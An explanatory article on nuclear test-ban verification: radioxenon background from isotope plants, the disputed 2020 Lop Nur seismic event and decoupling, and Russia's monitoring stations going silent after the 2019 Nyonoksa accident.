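The effect varies widely between stations. CTBTO (2013) reported that one station had up to 400 xenon detections a year and others only one. At another station in 2019, about 20% of samples contained xenon-133 above the detector's limit. If a fifth of samples contain xenon without a nuclear test, xenon is at most five times as likely after a test, so finding it there multiplies the odds of a test by at most five. Counting only readings higher than 95% of the station's usual ones would raise the maximum to 20, but analysts would then overlook a weak signal from a real test.

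### How much each source releases

The table gives amounts of xenon-133 in becquerels (one becquerel is one radioactive decay per second). *A Review of Global Radioxenon Background Research and Issues* (Bowyer, 2020) gives the range for leaks, and the other figures come from Bowyer's 2014 slides.

| Source | Xenon-133, becquerels |
|---|---|
| One power reactor, per day | about 10⁹ |
| One medical isotope plant, per day | 10⁹ to 10¹³ |
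| One-kiloton explosion, total produced | about 10¹⁶ |
| Underground explosions, amount that escapes | below 10⁹ to 10¹⁵ |

A medical isotope plant at the top of its emission range would need almost three years to release as much xenon-133 as a one-kiloton explosion produces. But rock traps most of the gas from an underground test. The North Korean tests of 2006 and 2013 probably released around 10¹⁴ becquerels each, which the same plant would release in ten days. A well-contained test that leaked only 10¹¹ becquerels would release as much as the plant does in about 15 minutes.

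The amount of gas a station detects also depends on its distance from each source, so a small leak nearby can still stand out. But the amount alone usually can't show whether the gas came from a bomb.

### Ratios between the isotopes

The network measures four forms of xenon: xenon-135 (half-life 9.1 hours), xenon-133m (2.2 days), xenon-133 (5.25 days) and xenon-131m (11.84 days). The "m" marks a nucleus in a long-lived excited state. Fission produces all four, but their proportions depend on how long the fission lasted.

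In a reactor that runs steadily, each isotope builds up until it decays as fast as fission makes it. Its activity then equals its production rate, whatever its half-life. A bomb makes all its atoms at once, so the activity just afterward is

activity = number of atoms × ln 2 / half-life

Short-lived isotopes are therefore much more prominent after an explosion. Comparing the two cases, the ratio of xenon-135 to xenon-133 is higher for the bomb by a factor equal to the ratio of their half-lives:

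126 hours / 9.1 hours ≈ 14

For xenon-133m and xenon-131m, the same calculation gives about 5. These figures ignore the radioactive iodine that turns into xenon and the neutrons that destroy xenon-135 inside a reactor, and the real difference can be much larger. *A Method for Identification and Assessment of Radioxenon Plumes by Absorption in Polycarbonates* puts the ratio of xenon-135 to xenon-133 at up to 10,000 times higher after an underground explosion than in a release from a reactor.

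Medical isotope plants are harder to distinguish from nuclear tests than power reactors are. Their targets spend too little time in the reactor for the longer-lived isotopes to build up fully, so the resulting mixture is closer to a bomb's.

The CTBTO's data center flags a sample as a possible fresh release from an explosion if the ratio of xenon-135 to xenon-133 exceeds 5, or the ratio of xenon-133m to xenon-131m exceeds 2. Kalinowski, Auer and colleagues, in *Applications in nuclear explosion monitoring using predictive source models for radioxenon discharges from nuclear facilities*, compared these thresholds with measurements from the chimneys of isotope plants. The first ratio never exceeded 5, but the second exceeded 2 in a few outliers, so an ordinary release from a plant can raise a false alarm.

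Simulations had suggested that the plants' mixture would resemble a bomb's, but Friese, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025), in *New insights into isotopic activity ratios of discharges from nuclear facilities*, found from the chimney data that the two differ whenever xenon-131m is present. A distant station can use this difference only if it detects the xenon-131m, which it often can't.

### When the ratios fail

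The main problem is that the xenon isotope ratios fall as the gas ages. In the week after the gas escapes, the ratio of xenon-135 to xenon-133 falls by a factor of more than 100,000, and the ratio of xenon-133m to xenon-131m falls by a factor of about 6. Gas that would have exceeded both thresholds on the first day may exceed neither by the time it reaches a station.

Analysts can allow for a sample's age by plotting one ratio against the other. Decay moves a sample almost straight down this chart because xenon-135 disappears much faster than the rest. The line that separates explosions from reactors is also nearly vertical, so an old sample tends to stay on the correct side. Bowyer's review calls comparing all four isotopes the most powerful technique available, but says at least one is usually too faint to measure.

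The xenon-133 that reached a monitoring station in Japan after North Korea's 2013 test would have been indistinguishable from the background if the station hadn't also detected a second isotope, xenon-131m. The samples from the January 2016 test fell just short of having a measurable second isotope. De Meutter and colleagues estimated that the first three contained 0.16 to 0.24 millibecquerels of xenon-131m per cubic meter, below the station's detection limit of 0.27 to 0.29.

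Gas that escapes very early causes a different problem, because most of a bomb's xenon-133 forms from iodine-133 over about the first three days, and the iodine is much less likely to escape from the cavity. The mixture in the air therefore depends on when the gas escaped, which analysts generally don't know.

The chart also assumes that each sample comes from a single source. Extra xenon-133 from another source can push a harmless sample across the line and cause a false alarm, according to Bowyer's review, while extra xenon-131m can make an explosion look like a reactor. This is a realistic worry because Saey, Ringbom and colleagues (2013) found sources that release xenon-131m independently of the other isotopes. Xenon-131m forms when the medical isotope iodine-131 decays.

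Power reactors can produce misleading ratios too. When a reactor starts up, its xenon-135 can be 600 times as concentrated as the other isotopes, and stations have sometimes detected xenon-135 by itself. In regions with many reactors, start-ups were more common than monitoring scientists had expected.

### Listing the sources and subtracting them

When analysts can't tell from the isotope ratios whether xenon came from a nuclear test or a medical isotope plant, they can try to calculate how much the known plants should have contributed and check whether the station detected more than that. They need to know where the plants are, how much each released and when, and how the wind carried the gas.

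In *Setting the baseline for estimated background observations* (2017), Gueibe, Kalinowski and colleagues compiled a worldwide inventory of emissions and compared the resulting predictions with a full year of station data. For most stations, the predicted xenon-133 was of the same order of magnitude as the readings. That is accurate enough to explain why some stations detect xenon constantly, but a prediction could still be several times too high or too low, so it can't be used to subtract a plant's contribution from a particular sample.

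Plants' actual release records make the calculation much more precise. *International challenge to predict the impact of radioxenon releases* (Eslinger, Bowyer and colleagues, 2016) describes an exercise in which research groups tried to predict one station's readings. With measurements from the plant's chimney, they could remove the plant's effect on the readings to within 10 to 15%.

Suppose a medical isotope plant adds 5 millibecquerels per cubic meter to a sample. If the estimate of that contribution has an error of 10 to 15%, subtracting it removes most of the plant's effect but leaves an uncertainty of 0.5 to 0.75 millibecquerels per cubic meter. A good detector in clean air can find about 0.2, so the station is still several times less sensitive than it would be without the plant. Bowyer calls the remaining problem a "fog". Even a perfect model of the wind wouldn't remove it completely,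 because radioactive decay is random and a detector's count fluctuates more as the background increases.

### The workshops and the emissions ceiling

In July 2009, monitoring scientists and isotope producers met in Strassoldo, Italy, for the first Workshop on Signatures of Medical and Industrial Isotope Production (WOSMIP). Four suppliers then made 95% of the world's molybdenum-99, according to Matthews, Bowyer and Saey's (2012) account of the workshop. A single meeting could therefore include most of the industry.

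The producers wanted to know how much xenon they could release without affecting the network. In *Maximum Reasonable Radioxenon Releases from Medical Isotope Production Facilities*, Bowyer, Kephart and colleagues (2013) proposed a ceiling of 5 × 10⁹ becquerels a day, as an amount that would have little effect on the stations and that a large plant could realistically achieve. The calculations indicated that the network would usually begin to detect a plant somewhere between 10⁹ and 10¹⁰ becquerels a day, so the ceiling is a rule of thumb from the middle of that range.

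The ceiling is about five times what one power reactor releases. A plant that releases 10¹² becquerels a day would have to cut its emissions 200-fold to meet it. It could do this by trapping the gas and letting it decay, which would take about 40 days for xenon-133. This cut would help far more than subtracting the plant's effect, since subtraction accurate to within 10% is roughly equivalent to a tenfold cut in emissions.

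The emissions ceiling is voluntary. In 2013, the head of the Belgian producer IRE signed a pledge to keep emissions low at a CTBTO conference in Vienna. When the American company NorthStar later signed, it was one of only six producers to have done so, according to Imaging Technology News. The pledge required little change from NorthStar, because its process releases no xenon. Producers can make molybdenum-99 by adding a neutron to molybdenum-98 or by knocking one out of molybdenum-100, and neither method involves fission.

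Isotope production has been moving. The Canadian site at Chalk River, once the world's largest source of radioactive xenon, stopped making isotopes in 2018. Bowyer had warned in 2014 that the spread of production to more countries was making the problem worse. He was particularly concerned that a new plant in South Korea could affect Takasaki, the Japanese station that detected xenon from the 2013 test. The hope at the time was to keep the Korean plant's releases below 10¹² becquerels a day, a level 200 times the proposed ceiling.

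The workshops have continued. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) reported in *Working together to separate benign from troublesome nuclear signals* (2022) that more than 100 scientists attended the one in Stockholm in June 2022. NNSA also reported a later workshop in Santiago, Chile.

### Detectors in the chimneys

The Source Term Analysis of Xenon project, or STAX, grew out of this cooperation. Its engineers install slightly modified commercial detectors in plants' chimneys, and the readings go to a central database that monitoring scientists can use. By June 2022 the project, funded by several US government agencies, had equipment in Argentina, Australia, Belgium, the United Kingdom and the United States.

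Frequent measurements matter because the plants' emissions follow the working day, and a monthly average would hide peaks that a station might record a few days later. *Analysis of Radioxenon Detections in the UK* describes how Britain's national data center already uses a live feed from an isotope plant in Belgium to interpret its detections.

The project has also started to cover power reactors. *Radioxenon emissions from nuclear power plants and medical isotope production facilities*, by Friese, Petts and colleagues, presents data from an advanced gas-cooled reactor and a boiling water reactor. By September 2025, the researchers were using STAX data to predict which isotopes particular stations would detect. But the project is still a long way from covering every important source. In a 2020 review, Bowyer wrote that some isotope plants were poorly documented and that average emissions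 from some major known plants were missing. Research reactors are another gap, and *Global radioxenon emission inventory from nuclear research reactors* describes itself as the first attempt to assess their total emissions.

### Why a short list of sources helps

The approach works as well as it does because a few sources produce most of the background, and a short list of sources is useful only when that is true. If the major isotope plants release ten times as much xenon as all power plants, subtracting the isotope plants' releases perfectly would remove about 91% of the combined total. If the proportions were reversed, it would remove only about 9%.

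The plants also stay in one place, so scientists can enter a chimney's coordinates once as the starting point for a wind model and use them for years. The owners are identifiable companies and institutes with a product to protect. They had little reason to refuse to cut xenon emissions, because xenon is a waste gas and a plant can release less of it without making fewer isotopes. For Bowyer and Saey, the effort had to keep monitoring effective without harming the supply of medical isotopes.

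The network's experience with iodine-131 gives some idea of how small, numerous and mobile sources complicate monitoring. A station in Panama has repeatedly detected this isotope with no known isotope plant nearby, probably because hospital patients who were given it breathe some of it out near the station. Analysts can't put a detector on every patient or include patients' movements in a wind model, so they can only learn to expect such readings and discount them. This is manageable for one station and one isotope, but it would be a much more serious problem if most of the xenon background came from patients, or if the harmless sources were wild microbes, since there would be no owner to ask about them.

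A single large plant whose owner kept its emissions secret could also obscure small tests across a whole region, and the treaty does not ban xenon releases from factories. Analysts could estimate the plant's releases from readings at nearby stations, but they would be using the same kind of data to measure the background and to look for a test.

Even when plants share their data, a state planning a secret test could exaggerate the releases from an isotope plant near the test site. Analysts would then subtract too much from their measurements and attribute the bomb's xenon to the plant. Other stations downwind would probably expose a large exaggeration, but a small one would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary error in the wind model and might be enough to hide a small leak from the test.

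## The disputed 2020 event at Lop Nur

A state can't hide a secret nuclear test by blaming its xenon on an isotope plant if seismometers have already revealed the test. US officials say China muffled the shock of a test on 22 June 2020 by setting off the device in an underground cavity at Lop Nur, its old test site in the northwestern region of Xinjiang. China denies it. The IMS recorded a signal that day, but it was too weak for independent experts to determine the cause.

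### The accusation and the denial

The recording came from PS23, a primary seismic station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometers from Lop Nur. At 9:18 Coordinated Universal Time it picked up an event of magnitude 2.75. By the rule of thumb for hard rock, an unmuffled explosion at the network's 500-ton threshold would have a magnitude of about 4.2 and produce waves about 30 times as strong.

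On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests, including one in 2020, and had been preparing for tests "in the hundreds of tons". *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes this as the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations under the test ban. A 2019 US report had said only that China "probably" carried out tests or experiments in 2018. The timing was awkward for the United States, since President Trump had announced a few months earlier that it would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries.

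Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, named the station and gave the magnitude on 17 February. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* quotes him as saying there was "very little possibility" that the event was anything but a single explosion, and calling the data "entirely not consistent with an earthquake". Six days later in Geneva, Newsday reported, he made the weaker claim that it was "a probable explosion".

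China's disarmament ambassador did not directly address the charge on the day DiNanno made it, according to ThePrint. On 11 February a foreign ministry spokesman called it "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. Williams (2026), in *Trump-Xi Jinping, the nuclear dossier emerges*, relays a Wall Street Journal report from September 2026 that US officials had since pressed China for an answer in confidential talks on the sidelines of meetings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca.

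### Two statements from the CTBTO

The CTBTO responded on the day of DiNanno's speech with *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026). It responded again on the day of Yeaw's talk with a second statement by Floyd (2026), which changed the wording in important ways.

| | 6 February 2026 | 17 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the IMS recorded | No event "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" | "Two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart" |
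| What it can do above about 500 tons | "Detecting" nuclear test explosions | "Identifying" events consistent with them |
| Conclusion | More detailed analyses had not changed the finding | Impossible to assess the cause with confidence from this data alone |

Both statements can be true if "consistent with" in the first means that an event has passed the analysts' tests for an explosion. But a reader of the first statement alone could easily conclude that the network had recorded nothing of interest, or even that the CTBTO had cleared China. The second statement shows that both conclusions would be wrong.

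The change from "detecting" to "identifying" is also a substantive correction. PS23 detected an event that, without muffling, would correspond to an explosion about a hundredth the size of the 500-ton threshold. At least in this region, then, the network can detect events much smaller than 500 tons, but 500 tons is roughly the threshold for identifying them. Floyd added that the treaty has ways to resolve disputed claims, but that nobody can use them until it enters into force.

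### How a cavity muffles an explosion

DiNanno and Yeaw both said that China had used decoupling, which means firing the device in a large underground cavity. An explosive packed tightly against rock vaporizes and crushes the rock around it and pushes the rest outward, which starts the seismic waves. In a large cavity, the hot gas spreads out before it reaches the wall, so it presses on the rock much less. If the pressure is low enough, the wall flexes and springs back without breaking. Most of the energy then stays in the cavity as hot, compressed gas, though some still escapes as seismic waves.

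*An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) gives a cavity radius of about 20 meters for a one-kiloton explosion. A sphere of that size has a volume of 33,500 cubic meters, so digging it would mean removing around 90,000 metric tons of granite. The gas pressure depends on the energy released per cubic meter, so the volume has to grow in proportion to the yield. A 380-ton test would need about 12,700 cubic meters, and a 10-kiloton test about 335,000.

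There is little evidence for the often-cited maximum for decoupling, a reduction by a factor of 70. Ford (2026), in *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications*, traces the figure to at least one historical test of about 0.4 kilotons. This appears to be Sterling, which the United States fired in a Mississippi salt dome, in a cavity left by an earlier nuclear explosion. A country that copied this method today would first have to set off a larger, unmuffled explosion, which the network would probably detect. The Soviet Union also fired a device in an existing cavity, at Azgir, and Kitov writes that this hid the test from seismometers outside the country.

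Cavities in hard rock seem to muffle explosions less well. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academy of Sciences that puts the reduction at a factor of 20 to 40. Spherical cavities muffle best, and Kitov reports factors of only 5 to 10 from chemical explosions in long, tunnel-like cavities.

Experts disagree about which kind of rock China had available. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, call the site geologically suited to decoupling because it is built into a salt lake. Liang writes that China's earlier tests there took place in granite or other rock. Liang's account seems more reliable, since a salt lake at the surface doesn't imply a thick body of salt around the test tunnels. If Liang is right, a decoupling factor of 70 is too high for this case.

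Rock also makes it harder to contain the gas. Kitov argues that vaporized material can seep up through cracks in hard rock, so a test could be easy to detect even if seismometers miss it. That probably overstates how easy detection would be, since four of North Korea's six tests in hard rock produced no clear xenon detection. But an evader can't rely on the rock to stay sealed, and thick salt, which would hold the gas much better, isn't available everywhere. The public evidence against China is seismic, and neither of Floyd's statements mentions a xenon reading.

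The evader also has to predict how large the explosion will be and how well the cavity will muffle it. The National Academy report called uncertainty about the actual amount of muffling "a difficult technical challenge", and a rehearsal would run the same risk of exposure as the test itself. The yield might also be larger than the designers expected. Rodgers and Bermudez recall Coulomb-C, a 1957 US safety test that unexpectedly produced 500 tons, which a cavity dug for 50 tons would have muffled poorly.

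### Five tons or several hundred

The hard-rock rule used for the North Korean tests gives the unmuffled yield of a magnitude 2.75 event:

Y = 10^((2.75 − 4.45) / 0.75) = 10^(−2.27) ≈ 0.0054 kilotons, or 5.4 tons

If a cavity had reduced the apparent yield by a factor of 70, the real yield would have been about 380 tons. The table shows how this estimate changes with the assumptions. The second row starts from an estimate that Ford attributes to Yeaw, of 10 tons for a nuclear explosion or 5 tons for a conventional one. The third uses the lower constant for the Nevada test site. The last assumes that, below one kiloton, the strength of the waves is proportional to the yield.

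| Starting assumption | Unmuffled, tons | Reduced 20-fold | Reduced 40-fold | Reduced 70-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-rock rule | 5.4 | 110 | 220 | 380 |
| Yeaw's estimate | 10 | 200 | 400 | 700 |
| Nevada constant | 18 | 370 | 740 | 1,300 |
| Proportional below one kiloton | 20 | 400 | 800 | 1,400 |

The yields in all of these rows are uncertain. Seismologists fitted the hard-rock rule to explosions of a kiloton and more, so using it here extends it downward by a factor of about 200. An error of 0.3 in the magnitude, which is easy to make with a single station, would change the yields by a factor of 2.5 under the hard-rock rule with either constant, and by a factor of about 2 if wave strength is proportional to yield.

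The yield estimate also depends on whether the factor of 70 applies to measured yield or to the strength of the seismic waves. Liang describes it as a reduction in yield, but seismologists often express decoupling in terms of wave strength. A 70-fold reduction in wave strength lowers the magnitude by 1.85. On that reading, the same explosion without a cavity would have had a magnitude of 4.6, which the hard-rock rule converts to 1.6 kilotons.

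Press accounts differ partly because some give the yield without muffling and others give the yield that a cavity could have hidden. In NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian organization that monitors for nuclear tests, puts the yield at perhaps tens of tons without muffling, and hundreds of tons or even a kiloton with it. SWP's *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from a German foreign policy institute, starts from 10 tons and multiplies by 20 to 40 to account for muffling.

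SWP then argues that a yield of 200 to 400 tons strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, because permitted experiments with chemical explosives are smaller. This argument is circular, because the seismic signal by itself implies only about 5 to 20 tons, and the larger figure follows only if one assumes that somebody was hiding a bigger explosion. Without that assumption, a few tons of chemical explosive, which the treaty allows, would be enough to produce the signal.

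### What one station can't settle

NORSAR found the signal independently. According to Liang, its analysts saw compressional waves that were strong relative to the shear waves, as expected from an explosion. But they warned that natural earthquakes can produce the same pattern, particularly in data from only one good station, and concluded that they could neither confirm nor refute the US claim.

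The number of stations matters because an earthquake sends out strong compressional waves in some directions and strong shear waves in others, so an ordinary earthquake can look like an explosion from a single station. Stations on several sides would reveal the unevenness. A weak signal makes this mistake more likely, because the shear waves may disappear into the background noise and make the compressional waves look stronger than they were.

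The location is uncertain for similar reasons. At 720 kilometers, an error of one degree in the direction of the incoming waves shifts the estimated location sideways by about 13 kilometers. NORSAR said it could not tightly constrain the position. Floyd's coordinates for the two events are about 59 kilometers apart.

The 59-kilometer distance conflicts with SWP's reading of the double signal as an explosion followed 12 seconds later by the cavity's collapse, because both would have happened in the same place. The coordinates may be wrong by that much, in which case SWP's reading could still be right, but the claim that the event was at the test site would be weaker. Good decoupling also depends on the cavity walls springing back intact, so a cavity that collapsed within seconds probably didn't muffle the explosion very well.

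One station can be enough in better conditions. Kitov and Rozhkov used a single array to separate North Korea's explosions from their aftershocks with a stated probability above 99.99%, but they had known examples of both from the same small area. China's underground tests at Lop Nur before 1996 offer some comparison. NORSAR (2002) used them to calibrate 23 stations for watching the site, though most had recorded only a few of the explosions. Those tests had yields of about one kiloton or more, and nobody outside China is known to have a recording of a small, muffled explosion there.

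The region also has many harmless events. Kitov reprocessed IMS data from 21 to 23 June 2020 for an area slightly larger than France. He used earlier events as templates, a method that can lower the detection threshold about tenfold. The CTBTO's reviewed bulletin listed one event in the area for that period, while his software produced 30 candidates. Twenty of them fell between 6:00 and 15:00, which suggested to him that most came from mines and other industry. The disputed event, at 9:18, also fell within those hours.

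If those 30 events had been spread evenly over the area, one would occur within 50 kilometers of any given point about once a week. But they clustered at spots with a history of activity, so the rate at Lop Nur could be much lower. Analysts also had not checked the software's list. Yeaw counters the mining explanation by saying the signal looked like a single blast. Mines usually set off many charges in quick succession. This is a reasonable argument against an ordinary mine blast, but it does not rule out every use of chemical explosives.

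Earthquakes happen near the site. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, studied one of magnitude 4.8 and found that its waves resembled those of earlier local earthquakes more than those of nuclear tests. They could make this comparison because the waves were more than 100 times as strong as those of the 2020 event, and stations as far away as Alaska recorded them well.

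More nearby stations would make it easier to identify an event of magnitude 2.75. Even in North Korea, only the two nearest IMS arrays, about 400 kilometers away, can detect aftershocks below magnitude 3, according to *Distinguishing the aftershock sequences of the DPRK5 and DPRK6 underground nuclear tests* (2021). A dense regional network would locate an event more accurately, give some idea of its depth, and record compressional and shear waves from several directions. Newsday reported Yeaw's claim that China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its own site in Nevada. If China released recordings from Xinjiang as dense as those Chinese seismologists used after North Korea's 2017 test, they might well settle whether the 2020 event was an earthquake.

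### Satellite images and secret intelligence

Rodgers and Bermudez, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), looked for other evidence in commercial satellite images of Lop Nur's northern tunnel area. They compared images from 26 March 2020 and 25 June 2020, three days after the alleged test, and saw no significant change. They consider this inconclusive, because China could have used another part of the site, or a test could have left nothing visible on the surface. The images are also weak evidence about digging, since workers could have finished a cavity before March.

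The CSIS researchers also searched earthquake databases and found nothing at the site. The nearest candidate, which the US Geological Survey rated at magnitude 4.1, was about 200 kilometers away. It occurred at 6:38 p.m. local time, or 10:38 in Coordinated Universal Time if "local" means Beijing time. This matches the one event in the CTBTO's bulletin to the minute, so it was almost certainly the same event, 80 minutes after the disputed one. The lack of a recorded event at the site is weak evidence that nothing happened there, since even the CTBTO's bulletin for the region is, by Kitov's estimate, complete only above about magnitude 4.

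Ford, who used to hold DiNanno's job, finds the accusation "highly credible" anyway. He infers that the officials have secret intelligence, because they said China had been preparing for tests of a particular size, which no seismometer could have shown. Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether such intelligence exists. Ford isn't neutral, since DiNanno once worked for him and Ford wants the United States to conduct small tests of its own. According to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the claim at the time of Yeaw's talk.

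Ford and Dando could disagree this much without either misreading the signal. Suppose a nuclear test was ten times as likely as anything else to produce the signal at PS23. An analyst who starts with odds of 100 to 1 against a test ends up at 10 to 1 against. An official who has seen convincing signs of test preparations might start at even odds and end up at 10 to 1 in favor. Outsiders can check the seismic evidence, because the IMS shares its data, but they can't check the evidence of test preparations, which probably matters more.

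### The Nevada experiment

On 30 September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives in P Tunnel at the Nevada National Security Site. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026) reports that the aim was to get better at detecting decoupled explosions, the kind the United States accuses China of hiding. The agency will use the data to check its models and improve its detection software.

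The experiment is useful because few people have recorded a decoupled explosion. The engineers also released small amounts of radioactive material that instruments can follow, called radiotracers, which presumably stand in for the xenon that a nuclear device would leave in the cavity. If the measurements show how much gas escapes and how quickly, they could help analysts decide when and where to look for it.

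One experiment in Nevada won't decide what happened at Lop Nur, because the rock there is different and the only good recording is six years old. The experiment might still change how experts read that recording. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that similar US experiments between 2021 and 2023 could explain why DiNanno was so much more definite than earlier US reports, though this is speculation.

### Failure or deterrent

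If the US account is right, the network arguably failed in a case that mattered. The treaty bans explosions of every size, and a government would have broken it without the network being able to prove it. The public learned of the event more than five years later, from a rival government with its own reasons to make the accusation. Such a test could also have been useful. According to the National Academy report, explosions under 100 tons are useful for safety tests and for developing simple low-yield weapons, and tests of 100 tons to one kiloton can help improve implosion designs.

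Decoupling also lets a state hide a larger test. In principle, a hard-rock cavity that reduced the apparent yield 20-fold would make a 10-kiloton test look like a 500-ton one.

On the alternative reading, China would presumably have tested at larger yields if nobody were monitoring. Its underground tests at Lop Nur before 1996 ranged up to about 650 kilotons. The alleged test was probably less than a thousandth the size of the largest of those, and far too small to try out a complete hydrogen bomb. PS23 still recorded the event. To hide even a test that small, China would have had to dig a special cavity, guess how well it would work, and rely on the rock to contain the gas.

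Supporters of this view can easily exaggerate the expense. A cavity of 12,700 cubic meters has the volume of about five Olympic swimming pools, which isn't much digging for a government that already maintains tunnels at the site. The burden becomes serious at higher yields, and the 10-kiloton test would need a spherical cavity about 86 meters across, deep underground. The best evidence for strong decoupling comes from a test of 0.4 kilotons in salt, so a careful government would have good reason not to risk a much larger one.

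The second reading therefore seems right about large tests and the first about small ones. The detection threshold deters a cheating state from the tests that would teach it most, but leaves it fairly free to carry out tests of a few hundred tons or less. That gap is tolerable for nuclear weapons because what a state can learn from a test depends so much on the test's size. A similar gap would be hard to accept for a danger that can do its full damage while still too small to detect.

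## The 2019 Nyonoksa explosion and the stations that stopped reporting

The station that recorded the disputed event near Lop Nur is in Kazakhstan, where China can't switch it off. Many other IMS stations are in countries whose compliance they help to check, and those countries' own staff run them. This became a problem in August 2019, when a missile accident in northern Russia released radioactive material and five of Russia's seven radionuclide stations stopped sending data to Vienna.

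### An accident on the White Sea

The explosion happened at 9:00 Moscow time on 8 August 2019 at Nyonoksa, a navy test range on the White Sea. One seismic and three infrasound stations recorded it, according to the University of Vienna's *The nuclear accident of 8 August 2019 in Nyonoksa near Severodvinsk (Russia)*. NORSAR's *New data sheds further light on description of incidents reported in North-Russia* concludes from the seismic signal that the explosion was in contact with the ground or the water. It also describes a weaker signal, about two hours later, that may have come from a mine in Finland.

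Russia's Defense Ministry said that a rocket engine had exploded without releasing radiation. But the state weather agency, Roshydromet, measured a brief radiation peak of about 16 times the normal level in the nearby city of Severodvinsk, according to an Associated Press report in the News Tribune. That was still less than passengers receive on a long flight.

Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, said that five of its engineers had died while testing an "isotope power source". This could describe a nuclear battery, which makes electricity from the heat of radioactive decay, without a chain reaction. But later that month Roshydromet named four isotopes it had found in Severodvinsk, all of them fission products (Pollack, 2019, *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures*). One was barium-139, which loses half its radioactivity every 83 minutes, so atoms must have been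 splitting only hours earlier. This evidence fits a reactor much better than a battery.

Thomas DiNanno, the official who would accuse China over Lop Nur in 2026, gave the US account in October. He said in *General Debate Statement* (DiNanno, 2019) that Russia had been recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile that had lain on the seabed since a failed test in early 2018, and that a nuclear reaction caused the explosion.

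### Five stations out of seven

The wind carried the radioactive plume over European Russia and then toward Siberia. The table compares the dates the stations stopped sending data with the plume's arrival times in a CTBTO simulation. The arrival times come from the University of Vienna page, and the other dates come mainly from Finnegan (2019), *Russia says it doesn't have to share data on nuclear blast*, and Webb (2019), *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns*.

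| Station | Stopped sending | Simulated arrival of the plume (UTC) | Status by 20–21 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubna | 10 August | 10 August, 12:00 | Silent |
| Kirov | 10 August | 11 August, 12:00 | Silent |
| Zalesovo | 13 August | 13 August, 18:00 | Reports conflict |
| Bilibino | 13 August | Outside the map | Sending again |
| Peleduy | By 13 August | Not given | Sending again |
| Ussuriysk and Kamchatka | Did not stop | Away from the plume | Sending |

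Russian officials told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues". But on 20 August the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that sending the data was "entirely voluntary" and that the accident was not the CTBTO's concern. Russia would have had little reason to argue that sending the data was voluntary if its equipment had just broken down.

The CTBTO avoided accusing anyone. Its head at the time, Lassina Zerbo, wrote of "technical problems" on 18 August but also published the simulation so readers could draw their own conclusions. The Moscow Times' *Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After Rocket Explosion, Monitor Says* (2019) reports that two days later he announced that Peleduy and Bilibino were working again and sending the missing data. He also praised the "excellent cooperation" of the Russian operators.

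Dubna and Kirov, the two stations closest to the explosion, were still not sending data on 21 August, according to Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019). Meduza lists the station in the Altai region, which is Zalesovo, as back online, whereas Zerbo named Bilibino. There seems to be no public record of whether the missing data from Dubna and Kirov ever reached Vienna.

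### Was it deliberate?

No order to switch the stations off has become public, so the claim that Russia silenced them on purpose is an inference, though a strong one. Pollack reports that Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, a scientist at the same research center, calculated that five stations were extraordinarily unlikely to fail independently within days of each other.

A rough version is easy to do. Radionuclide stations delivered 95.5% of their data on average in 2024, so suppose that each one is off 4.5% of the time. If failures are independent, the probability that at least five of seven stations are off at a given moment is

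21 × 0.045⁵ × 0.955² + 7 × 0.045⁶ × 0.955 + 0.045⁷ ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁶

or about one in 280,000.

This rules out five separate breakdowns. A single fault in a shared communications link could also silence several stations, but the pattern makes that hard to believe. The stations stopped in at least two waves three days apart. Three of them stopped within about a day of the plume's simulated arrival, and the two stations that kept working were away from its path. Bilibino fits less well because it is in the far east of Russia, outside the simulation's map. The station there may have had a real fault, or Russia may have switched off more stations than it needed to.

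DiNanno treated the matter as settled. Business Insider quotes him as saying that Russia's reaction was "immediately to cover it up" and shut off the stations. "Immediately" is an exaggeration, since the first two stations to stop reporting kept sending data until 10 August.

Russia's motive is less certain than the shutdown. Daryl Kimball, an arms control expert quoted on the University of Vienna page, thought Russia probably wanted to hide technical details of the missile's engine. That is plausible because the mixture of isotopes in the air can reveal something about a reactor, and every signatory has a right to the network's data. Pollack suggests that officials may instead have wanted to avoid alarm and embarrassment at home. Roshydromet later published four isotopes, which counts somewhat against both explanations, but four isotopes from one city reveal little about an engine's design.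 Kimball's explanation therefore seems more likely, though it is still a guess.

### The host's hand on the switch

A CTBTO spokesperson told Finnegan that Ryabkov was right about the law, because data sharing is "not binding" until the treaty takes effect. Once in force, the *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) would require parties to provide data from their stations and forbid them to interfere with the verification system. A deliberate shutdown could then be a breach, and the 51-state Executive Council could ask the host country to correct it.

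Even then, a host could argue that it was protecting sensitive installations or confidential information unrelated to nuclear tests, which the treaty also allows. NORSAR considered the Nyonoksa accident outside the treaty's scope, so Russia could have said it was protecting a missile secret. But a host can't switch off a station for missile accidents alone, so while Dubna and Kirov weren't reporting, the network was also less able to detect debris from a nuclear test upwind of them.

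### What limits the damage

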